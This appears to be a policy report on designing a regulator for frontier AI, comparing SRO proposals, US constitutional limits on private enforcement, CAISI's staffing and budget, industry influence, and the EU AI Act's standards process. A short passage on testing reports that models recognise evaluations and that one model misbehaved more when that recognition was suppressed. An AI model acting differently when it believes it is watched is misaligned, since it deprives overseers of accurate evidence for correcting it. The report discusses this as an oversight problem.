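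Thomas published a fuller design later that month, partly because the other plans gave so little detail on who would check compliance and what would happen when a developer broke a rule. The SRO's technical staff would draft the rules. Separate enforcement staff would test models, including those a developer used only internally, and audit the developer's work from choosing training data to monitoring after release. The SRO's staff could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the government supervisor would concentrate on violations serious enough for large fines or suspending a model.

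| | Hassabis | Treasury-backed plan | Thomas, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the standards | The standards body | The new regulator, with industry's input | The SRO, subject to the supervisor's approval |
| Tests models | The same body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The new regulator | The SRO's enforcement staff |
| Enforces | Not specified | Not made public | The SRO, with the supervisor handling major cases |
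| Pays | Mostly industry | Not made public | Providers of computing power, through a levy |
| Supervises | The federal government | The SEC or a Treasury official | A new Commerce Department agency built from part of CAISI |

Thomas's design would prevent a repeat of NERC's long delay over winter protection. The supervisor could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, as FERC can, and write one itself if the SRO's answer was inadequate, as the SEC can.

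Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote on them. Cloud companies could offer a foreign model only after the SRO had certified it. Models whose weights anyone can download are harder to control, so Thomas would have the supervisor keep a register of approved ones. American companies that deploy them would have to promise not to weaken the models' safeguards. A determined individual could still download an unapproved model.

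### What happened to the executive order?

The administration drafted an executive order calling for an AI self-regulatory organization, but the order had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Gadinis.

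On 29 September Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The text leaves open the possibility that Congress or agencies might later turn these steps into law.

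*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other". FINRA's members do something like this, because one body applies the same rules to all of them. Under the accord, however, each company hires its own auditor to check its controls, so a company with weak controls could pass its audit while a competitor with stricter controls fails a different one.

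On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Bessent is also a member (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he and Bessent both know the FINRA model. But Trump appears not to have signed the SRO order by early December, and there is no public evidence that the task force has revived it.

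An executive order could create only part of an SRO. Thomas suggests that the president could sponsor a voluntary body under the Defense Production Act, which allows companies to make some agreements without breaking antitrust law. The government could then buy AI only from developers that followed the body's standards. Compulsory membership and binding rules would still need an act of Congress.

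### A dozen members instead of 3,000

Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, so it would have too few funders, as would an AI version of FASB. Thomas proposes charging providers of computing power instead of developers, within limits set by statute. The providers would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no developer could threaten to withhold its share. This is better than direct fees, but it would spread the funding less widely than it seems, because Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, all operate huge data centres and also develop models. The size of the SRO's budget should not depend on those companies' goodwill.

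Control of the board matters at least as much. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas would similarly give independent members of an AI board a lead of two or three seats. With FINRA's numbers, industry members voting together would need only two independents for a majority. Thomas would also require every new independent member to win majorities among both the industry members and the sitting independents. This is meant to find people whom companies respect, but it would let industry block any candidate known to be strict. Legislators could keep the independent majority and drop the industry veto.

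Thomas argues that competition would encourage enforcement, because each developer wants someone to scrutinise its rivals. That may work for a rule that burdens one company more than another. But the Nasdaq dealers were also rivals, and they tolerated a practice that profited all of them. Every AI developer could benefit from a biological-weapons test that is easy to pass, and their rivalry would not make it harder.

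Established companies might also write rules that are too expensive for newcomers to follow. Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so compliance adds little to the total. This seems right for companies that build the largest models from scratch, but less convincing for those that adapt existing models cheaply. A threshold based only on computing power might include or exclude those companies arbitrarily. Thomas sensibly lets the supervisor, not the SRO, change the threshold.

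In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could play a narrow part in regulating AI but argues that it must not replace public oversight. Steele also fears a system that protects a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

The 2008 crisis illustrates the danger of letting companies choose their supervision. In 2004 the SEC offered to supervise the five largest American investment banks as whole groups, under a programme they could leave at any time. By late September 2008 one had gone bankrupt, two had agreed to emergency sales, and the other two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, then closed the programme, saying "voluntary regulation does not work". The programme was not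 an SRO, and many banks with compulsory supervision also failed. But the accord and the first stage of Hassabis's plan would leave AI developers equally free to withdraw.

Thomas's design partly meets Steele's objection, since membership would be compulsory and a public agency could prosecute developers itself. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency an SRO's advantages, such as industry funding and salaries of around $1 million for engineers, but says that in practice it grants them only to SROs. The PCAOB, which regulates auditors, seems to be an exception, because Congress gave it industry funding and freedom from civil service pay scales but let accountants hold only two of its five seats. An AI regulator could copy this and use developers as advisers without giving them votes.

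### Should Congress break up the model?

Two groups of critics would keep some of FINRA's advantages but divide its work. Both would separate standard-setting from enforcement more than Thomas or Hassabis proposes.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, want to divide the work by who pays for it. They compare industry-funded testing to credit ratings before 2008, when banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. They would therefore separate three functions from the start:

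- **Specifications.** These would define what counts as safe and as adequately tested, and no money from AI companies could pay for them.
- **Infrastructure.** Companies could pay for shared testing tools, through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results were comparable.
- **Evaluation.** Institutions that serve the public interest would test the models. For example, the research organisation RAND could contribute national security expertise and the Center for Democracy & Technology expertise in civil rights.

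Nguyen and colleagues would also have each developer promise several years of funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones, in a single agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. The evaluators would need strong security, because a body that tests every company's unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats but would not write the tests.

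This is a good answer to the funding problem, because industry can do the least harm when it pays for tools that everyone can inspect. Neutral funding for the specifications would be harder to find. Congress could appropriate it, but the standard-setter would then depend on annual budgets, as NIST does. Nguyen and colleagues also say much less about who would punish a developer that failed an evaluation.

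The Cato Institute's commentary proposes that private bodies develop and run tests, while a public agency holds the power to force a developer to disclose information, fine it or keep its model off the market. A private body could take those steps only if its decision did not take effect until an agency had promptly reviewed it. The commentary would have several specialised testing bodies instead of one. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might supervise a body for cyber risks, and the Department of Health and Human Services one for biological risks. CAISI would decide which models counted as frontier models and set minimum requirements for all the tests.

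Competition between evaluators could produce better tests, but it could also reward lenient testing, as it did among the European companies that certify medical devices. The Cato Institute recognises this danger and relies on CAISI's minimum requirements to limit it. A general-purpose model would also need approval from several bodies. If three independent bodies each wrongly rejected 10% of safe models, the error rate used earlier, together they would block 27% of them. The plan better suits a specialised model, which would face only the tests relevant to its use.

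### What private bodies may do under the US Constitution

Congress cannot simply hand government power to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law under which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission approved, rejected or changed them. Courts have since asked whether a government agency keeps real control over the private body.

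Litigation over horseracing shows that the legality of private rule-making can depend on how much control a government agency has over the rules. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve each rule that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule was bad policy. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that this gave the FTC too little control. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the authority's rules, and the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits accepted the amended rule-making system.

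The appeals courts disagreed about enforcement. The authority could investigate, search premises and bring charges, and the FTC could review a penalty only after the authority had imposed it. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that this arrangement was unconstitutional because a private body was enforcing federal law without supervision. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the arrangement, mainly because the FTC could write rules that controlled how the authority used its powers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court vacated all three decisions and told the appeals courts to reconsider the cases in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had decided three days earlier.

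*Consumers' Research* concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Telecoms companies must contribute, and a private non-profit company estimates how much money the fund needs. The Court upheld the system by six votes to three. The private company could recommend figures, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided the contribution rate, appointed the company's board and could revise its projections. The Court also held that Congress did not have to set a numerical cap on the contributions. The ruling helps the case for an AI levy, provided the statute says clearly what the money is for and a public agency sets the amount.

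*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) is the case closest to the AI proposals. FINRA had accused Alpine, a small brokerage, of violating an earlier order more than 35,000 times, and began a fast-track case to expel it. An expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and Alpine would probably have closed before it could win an appeal. The D.C. Circuit held that expulsion before SEC review was probably unconstitutional, and barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had run out. It let the fast-track hearing continue. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the rest of FINRA's enforcement was lawful.

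An AI SRO that followed these decisions would give its supervisor the power to change every rule, as Thomas does. It would also need review by the public agency before it could drive a developer out of business or, probably, withdraw a major model from sale. Waiting for that review could be dangerous if someone was using the model to build a weapon, so the agency would need its own emergency power to suspend the model.

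A test before release is easier to reconcile with *Alpine*. Congress could itself prohibit the release of a frontier model until a public agency had accepted the SRO's test result, and give the agency a short deadline. Developers would object to the wait, but the agency would make the final decision instead of a private body.

Morgan (2026) makes a broader objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes many business regulations in court. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers, in many cases with the Senate's consent. Morgan argues that FINRA's leaders are federal officers because they enforce federal law, and that they weren't appointed as the clause requires. FINRA usually replies that it is a private company, so the clause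 doesn't apply. If courts accepted Morgan's argument, Congress would have to make the leaders of an AI SRO government appointees, which would make the body much more like the PCAOB than FINRA.

### What remains of independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*?

Congress tried to protect some regulators from political pressure by limiting the president's power to fire their leaders. The Supreme Court upheld such limits for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without claiming she had done anything wrong. The Court ruled for Trump in June 2026, which left only the Federal Reserve independent, according to Gadinis.

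Thomas argues that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another as the supervisor of an AI SRO, so Congress should choose based on expertise. The SEC has the most experience with SROs but no specialists in biological weapons. Thomas therefore prefers to build a supervisor from CAISI's testing staff and leave CAISI's work on voluntary standards at NIST.

It also makes a private board more attractive, since a president can't fire its members. Thomas would give them staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them, so a new administration could not replace the whole leadership at once, as the SEC nearly did at the PCAOB in January 2026.

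But the rulings on private bodies limit how much independence this can preserve. For the SRO's rules to be lawful, a public supervisor must be able to reject or change them, and the president can now fire the people who run that supervisor. A White House that wanted to help a favoured developer could have the supervisor weaken a test or overturn a penalty. Under Thomas's plan, it could also have the supervisor veto new board members and reject the SRO's budget. Morgan's argument would remove even the board's protection from dismissal, because if its members were federal officers, the president or someone answerable to the president would probably need the power to fire them.

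After *Slaughter*, Congress can still require an agency to consult the public, give reasons and stay within defined subjects, and courts can overturn decisions that break these rules. Thomas would apply such requirements whenever the supervisor rewrote a standard. They should also apply when the supervisor refuses to act on a violation, because a president can protect a company just as effectively by telling the supervisor not to act as by having it rewrite the standard. Courts rarely force agencies to bring cases, so the statute would need to require the supervisor to publish the SRO's findings and its own reasons for not acting, with dangerous technical details removed.

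## Who has the expertise to write and enforce frontier AI standards?

A supervisor that must publish its reasons for not acting needs staff who understand each case it declines, and AI developers pay such people far more than governments do.

The biological-weapons test shows how far the needs of the two jobs overlap.

| Need | To write the test | To enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement science | Choose the tasks, the comparison group and the pass mark | Judge whether a developer's shortcuts changed the result |
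| Knowledge of the threat | Know which steps in making a weapon are hardest | Decide which violations are urgent |
| Access to models | Try out draft tests on unreleased models | Rerun a sample of the developer's tests |
| Investigation | Learn how developers evade the current text | Read logs and evaluations, and question employees |
| Law and money | Consult and publish | Demand records, impose penalties and pay for years of litigation |

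The first three rows require much the same people. Suppose a developer's records show that its model gave novices no material help, but also that the model had only one attempt at each question and no software tools. An engineer would notice that this setup hid much of what the model could do. If only the standard-setter employs engineers, the enforcer has to borrow them, trust the developer's explanation or drop the case.

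Borrowed expertise helps only if decision-makers listen to it. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the technology days earlier. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, those evaluations had little apparent influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

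Developers' own employees could supply some of the missing knowledge. Brundage argues that when whistleblowers have strong protection, a lack of reports is informative, because outsiders can be more confident that they would eventually hear about flagrant violations. But the enforcer still needs someone who can tell a serious report from a mistaken one.

### Staff, money and access in 2026

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because it has two sources of money. ABC News gives its annual allocation as $10 million, about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget. Transformer gives a figure of about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years, and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much. These comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

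| Body | Staff | Money | Access to unreleased models | Can it compel access or impose penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Less than a third of the UK institute's | About $15 million | Voluntary agreements with five developers | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Almost six times CAISI's | Voluntary agreements | No |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 of all kinds in 2025 | Part of the European Commission's budget | Developers' cooperation or a formal demand | Yes, through the Commission |
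| METR | Dozens | Mostly donations | Whatever each developer agrees to | No |
| OpenAI, for scale | About 4,000 in late 2025 | Billions of dollars a year | Its own models | Not applicable |

The figure for British technical staff is the institute's own, as reported in AI Directory's *UK AI Security Institute Model for Government AI Testing*. The institute's funding seems to produce results. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is imperfect because CAISI may have reported problems privately, but it is consistent with the difference in size between the two bodies.

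The EU AI Office is stronger in legal powers than in technical expertise. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, obtain access to evaluate it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office's staff includes lawyers, policy officials and administrators as well as technical experts, and in 2025 it offered about €9 million for contractors to help it assess risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

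METR has plenty of technical skill but depends on developers' permission. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model, but METR needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff before publishing. A non-profit evaluator may reasonably accept this condition in exchange for confidential information, but an enforcer could hardly let the company under investigation approve its findings.

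The pay gap is the hardest to close. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the top of the ordinary federal pay scale at $195,200 in 2025. The UK institute has advertised packages of up to £145,000 for researchers, about the same amount, and METR has advertised salaries above $250,000. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's employees received an average of about $1.5 million in shares in 2025, more than seven times the top of the federal scale.

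IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. IFP's method implies about 185 people at an average full cost of $350,000, plus nearly $6 million for computing. A smaller CAISI costing $26 million could run basic evaluations, and the administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. IFP notes that officials prepared this request before Anthropic and OpenAI released models with much stronger hacking abilities.

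Congress has been cautious too. The House bill to authorise CAISI would allow $20 million a year. According to Roll Call, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire, but withdrew both. Transformer attributes the $20 million limit to a House rule on spending, not to a judgement about what the work costs.

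CAISI also has trouble keeping the people it can afford to hire. Collin Burns, the director who left within days in April, had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. In October the White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials onto its own staff, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). An expert choosing between CAISI and a developer has to consider job security as well as salary.

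### Tests that change with the tester

Even a well-staffed institution would struggle to set a lasting pass mark, because the same model can do well or badly depending on how it is tested, and especially on the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. IFP says that evaluators have to experiment to find the best setup, then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by trying every answer, or failed because the question was faulty.

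The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A standard that fails any model with a success rate above 50% would pass this model if the developer allowed one attempt and fail it if the developer allowed ten. An attacker can usually try more than once, so ten is the more realistic choice for many threats.

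Models can also recognise tests. In January 2026 Apollo Research, a British evaluator, examined early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It found no flagrant misbehaviour, but thought the results were weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo would have needed substantial further experiments to learn more, and Anthropic released the model less than two weeks after giving Apollo access. Anthropic had already found that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it misbehaved somewhat more in some scenarios.

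If the developer has run the test and the model has passed, an enforcer has no violation to act on, even if the evaluator doubts that the pass means much. A pass can also become outdated, because better scaffolding may push an unchanged model over the limit months after its release.

These problems are a reason to revise standards often. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) says that ISO typically revises its standards every five years, although a committee can start sooner. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent models anyone can download matched the hacking skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag lasted, hacking skills that only the best closed models had when a committee finished a cyber standard would reach downloadable models within about seven months, more than four years before the next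 scheduled revision.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of a regulatory plan that OpenAI published in June, warns that frequently revising standards leaves the body that sets them continuously open to influence from whoever knows the most. Khan proposes using the ordinary process for making binding American rules, with public comment and published reasons, which protects against capture but takes time.

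A compromise would be to revise different parts of a standard at different speeds. Legislators or a regulator could use a slow, open process to decide how much risk the public should bear. Technical staff could then quickly change the tests' tasks, tools and number of attempts, and publish their reasons unless the details would help an attacker. The two kinds of decision won't be fully separate, because a harder task changes how much risk a given score represents, but the division would stop a technical update from making policy more lenient without anyone noticing.

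### Should public or private bodies run the tests?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine existing auditing regimes, including aviation, medical software, accounting and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It splits each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence, then proposes three steps for deciding who should do what.

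1. Ask how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive or checking the company's claims is expensive.
2. Ask who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently.
3. Choose the auditor. The more critical the work, the more a public body should do itself or give to an auditor it appoints.

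For AI, this means public bodies should be directly involved in tests that require deep access to a model or could reveal how to make a weapon, including the biological-weapons test. Under public supervision, private auditors could check a developer's management, most of its security and its scores on standard benchmarks.

This division is sensible, although the evidence for it is limited. Stein and colleagues describe who audits what in other industries but acknowledge that they did not measure whether those arrangements work. The FAA, for example, is heavily involved in auditing aircraft and still missed the fault in the 737 MAX.

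Their staffing estimates are rougher still. To estimate how many people a public AI auditor would need, they scaled other regulators' audit staff to an American AI industry worth $25 billion a year. Scaling from aviation gave 600 to 900 people, and scaling from medical devices gave 100 to 200. Scaling from nuclear cybersecurity, where the regulator has about 40 audit staff, gave 1,250 to 2,000, which shows how sensitive the method is to the size of the comparison industry.

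Estimating from the workload also suggests a need for hundreds of staff. Stein and colleagues think that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. Testing a model for four kinds of threat would then take up to 48 people, and testing models from five developers at about the same time would take up to 240. The real number is probably lower, because releases rarely coincide and staff can reuse tests, but IFP's figure of 185 still looks reasonable and CAISI's present staff looks too small.

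A staff shortage would do the most damage in a system where evaluations have a deadline. OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release, but would let developers release them if CAISI did not finish in time. Khan points out that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up, and that even a completed evaluation could not block a release. Khan also suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from scratch.

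One body can write a test and another can run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares governments, government contractors, grant-funded outsiders and AI companies as developers of evaluations. Companies know their models best but have the clearest conflict of interest. A government could reasonably accept a company's tools for running tests, but it should not let the company choose which results count.

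### How companies influence AI policy

Governments short of experts often turn to the dominant technology companies, which, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out, have a stake in the advice they give.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how this influence works in the United States. The researchers held 17 anonymous online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer, academics and people from think tanks, mostly American. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer asked what regulation should achieve and what companies wanted, then showed a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

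Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, or steering attention towards some problems, measurements or solutions and away from others. Thirteen named direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named the selective release of information. Most of the experts feared that rules would be too weak or absent altogether. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, although this was a common complaint in public debate at the time.

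These counts rank the concerns of a small, non-random sample and can't measure how much influence companies had. The table may also have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues warn against reading the study as evidence that they had, and note that regulators need some industry participation to understand the technology.

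One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have better data than anyone else. A dispute over a standard, such as the pass mark for a biological test, can easily become a statistical one that only developers can win. None of the interviewees thought that companies were trying to shape the structure of regulation at the time, but in the summer of 2026 Google, Hassabis and OpenAI all published designs for new institutions.

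Newer research finds many of the same methods. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analysed news articles published around major international AI events and found 27 established patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares the techniques with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News coverage is a useful record of what companies did in public, but it misses private meetings and can't show whether a government would have chosen a different policy without the pressure.

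People also move in both directions between developers and government. Paul Christiano, who leads AI safety work at CAISI, used to run a research team at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. An official who hopes for a job at one of five companies has a reason to avoid offending them. These moves don't show that anyone acted improperly, though, and CAISI would be much weaker without recruits like Christiano.

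The companies don't all want the same rules. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who oppose strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour more regulation. This disagreement may keep any one company from dominating Congress, but it does little for people whose interests no company shares.

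Company influence over the text of standards is more direct. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its measurements with the companies it measures. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the administration's new task force may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. Company employees also sit on the European committee that is writing standards for the AI Act. These employees have knowledge the drafters need, so excluding them would probably make the standards worse.

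### Which remedies would help?

Higher pay is the obvious remedy, and governments can afford it for a few people. IFP says NIST could use special senior positions that pay more than the ordinary federal limit. But paying 20 engineers $1 million each would use up all of the $20 million a year in the House bill. It would be better to save exceptional salaries for those who lead evaluations, and to attract others with interesting work and secure jobs.

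Fees on developers could pay for much more. If five developers split IFP's $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million a year, less than 2% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. Stein and colleagues recommend combining such fees with public money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund for outside assessments, so that no evaluator depends on a single client. The payments should be compulsory, and a public body should decide how to spend them.

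Voluntary gifts are riskier. IFP supports a bill to create a NIST foundation that could accept money from companies and philanthropists for fellowships and joint projects. This money would not replace CAISI's core budget, but it might create the sort of pressure that FASB faced when it relied on donations. If Congress creates the foundation, it could at least bar developers from funding work on tests that their own models must pass.

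Secondments are cheap and quick. An American scheme lets agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profits and state governments, but not from ordinary companies. This restriction protects independence but excludes many of the people who have trained frontier models. Company-funded experts are a poor substitute, since one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that technical staff in Congress, some of whom companies help to fund, can make the strictest proposals less likely. IFP sees secondments as a stopgap that could not staff even its smaller version of CAISI.

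The standard-setter and the enforcer could share laboratories, including secure computers and specialist equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with high-security computing, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Building two such facilities would be wasteful. But if both bodies rely on the same laboratory staff, they will probably make the same mistakes, so the enforcer should send its own people to run some tests.

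Cooling-off periods, which stop officials from joining a developer for some time after they leave their posts, need to be narrow. A general two-year ban would deter many good recruits, since developers are the main employers in the field. The PCAOB's experience with KPMG suggests a narrower rule: a tester who knows the contents of a secret test should not work on the model that is about to take it. The government could also pay departing staff during a short ban. Wei and colleagues recommend better-funded ethics offices, after one interviewee told them these offices often know too little about AI companies to recognise a conflict of interest.

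A technical unit inside the enforcer would do the most to make a separated arrangement work. It could be small; 12 specialists would cost about $4.2 million a year at IFP's average cost. They could read logs, rerun suspicious tests and explain the results to the lawyers. They could also examine draft standards before the enforcer accepted them, as the FDA's staff do with device standards.

The unit would also need a guarantee that the enforcer will consider its views, because CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the Mythos decision. Legislators could require the enforcer to get the unit's written opinion before closing a serious case, and to give that opinion to the legislature's auditors if the enforcer decides not to act.

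## How does the EU AI Act divide the work, and what has happened so far?

The European Union uses two of the arrangements that American legislators are still debating. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, separates standard-setting from enforcement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Private committees write the standards, and national authorities enforce the law. For general-purpose models, which include all frontier models, the European Commission's AI Office is involved in both. It organised a group of independent experts to draft a code of practice, and it now investigates developers that may have broken the law.

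### A private committee for high-risk systems

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage the software's risks, use suitable data, keep logs and let people oversee it. The Act states these duties in general terms. The details come from JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Once the Commission has cited one of the committee's standards, a company that follows it gets the usual presumption of compliance, but companies may comply in other ways.

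Companies can certify most hiring software themselves. Some other high-risk systems, including AI in many medical devices, need approval from private certifiers like the one PIP deceived. National authorities can investigate, order a system off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission watches the drafting closely. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials observe JTC 21, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises compliance with the Act. The observers explain the law to the committee but don't draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found several problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail.

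The Commission also refused to accept an existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, as proof of compliance with the Act's rules on quality management. It found that the two had fundamentally different ideas of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 largely covers risks to the organisation that uses it, whereas the Act covers risks to people. Like the FDA's exclusion of parts of ISO 10993-1, this refusal suggests officials read standards carefully enough to use a reserve power well.

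The Commission says it may check whether a standard satisfies the law but may not otherwise interfere in the technical content. It can refuse to cite a standard that falls short. If the standards bodies reject its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", as it can for medical devices. Companies that follow these specifications get the same presumption of compliance.

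### Who sits on the committee?

In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21, with 55% from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

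Both figures could be right. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, and some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. Outsiders can't check this because CEN and CENELEC don't publish who employs the experts. The Commission says the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing, without permission, who said what in a meeting.

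Companies have no direct vote on the finished text, since only national standards bodies vote. Groups with other interests also hold some important positions. An association for small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on widening participation. The EU pays for some of this work, but a large AI company could spend as much on a few engineers. The consumer association ANEC gets an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions get €366,000, and these sums cover their work on all standards, not only those on AI.

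Corporate Europe Observatory wants the committee to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude AI companies and the expertise the committee needs. That is a fair objection to a ban on conflicts, but publishing each expert's employer would exclude nobody and would help outsiders notice and expose a captured committee.

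The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully. But it encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to work more openly.

### When a private text becomes EU law

The Commission has to take such care over privately written standards because of two judgments by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued Irish Asphalt after pyrite in the crushed rock it supplied swelled beneath a youth centre in Dublin and cracked the building. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for such rock.

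The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. The Commission requests the standard, monitors the drafting and checks the result, and the standard has legal effects once the Commission cites it. Irish law, not the standard, still governed the builder's contract claim.

As a result, the Court of Justice makes the final decision on what a cited AI standard means, whatever the committee intended or an enforcer prefers. The ruling also made the Commission more responsible for the standards it cites. The Commission has since tightened its checks, which probably slows citation, and moved the citations to the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation.

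*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned public access to these standards, which national standards bodies sell to fund their work. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled that the public interest in reading the law outweighed those interests, but it did not abolish copyright in standards.

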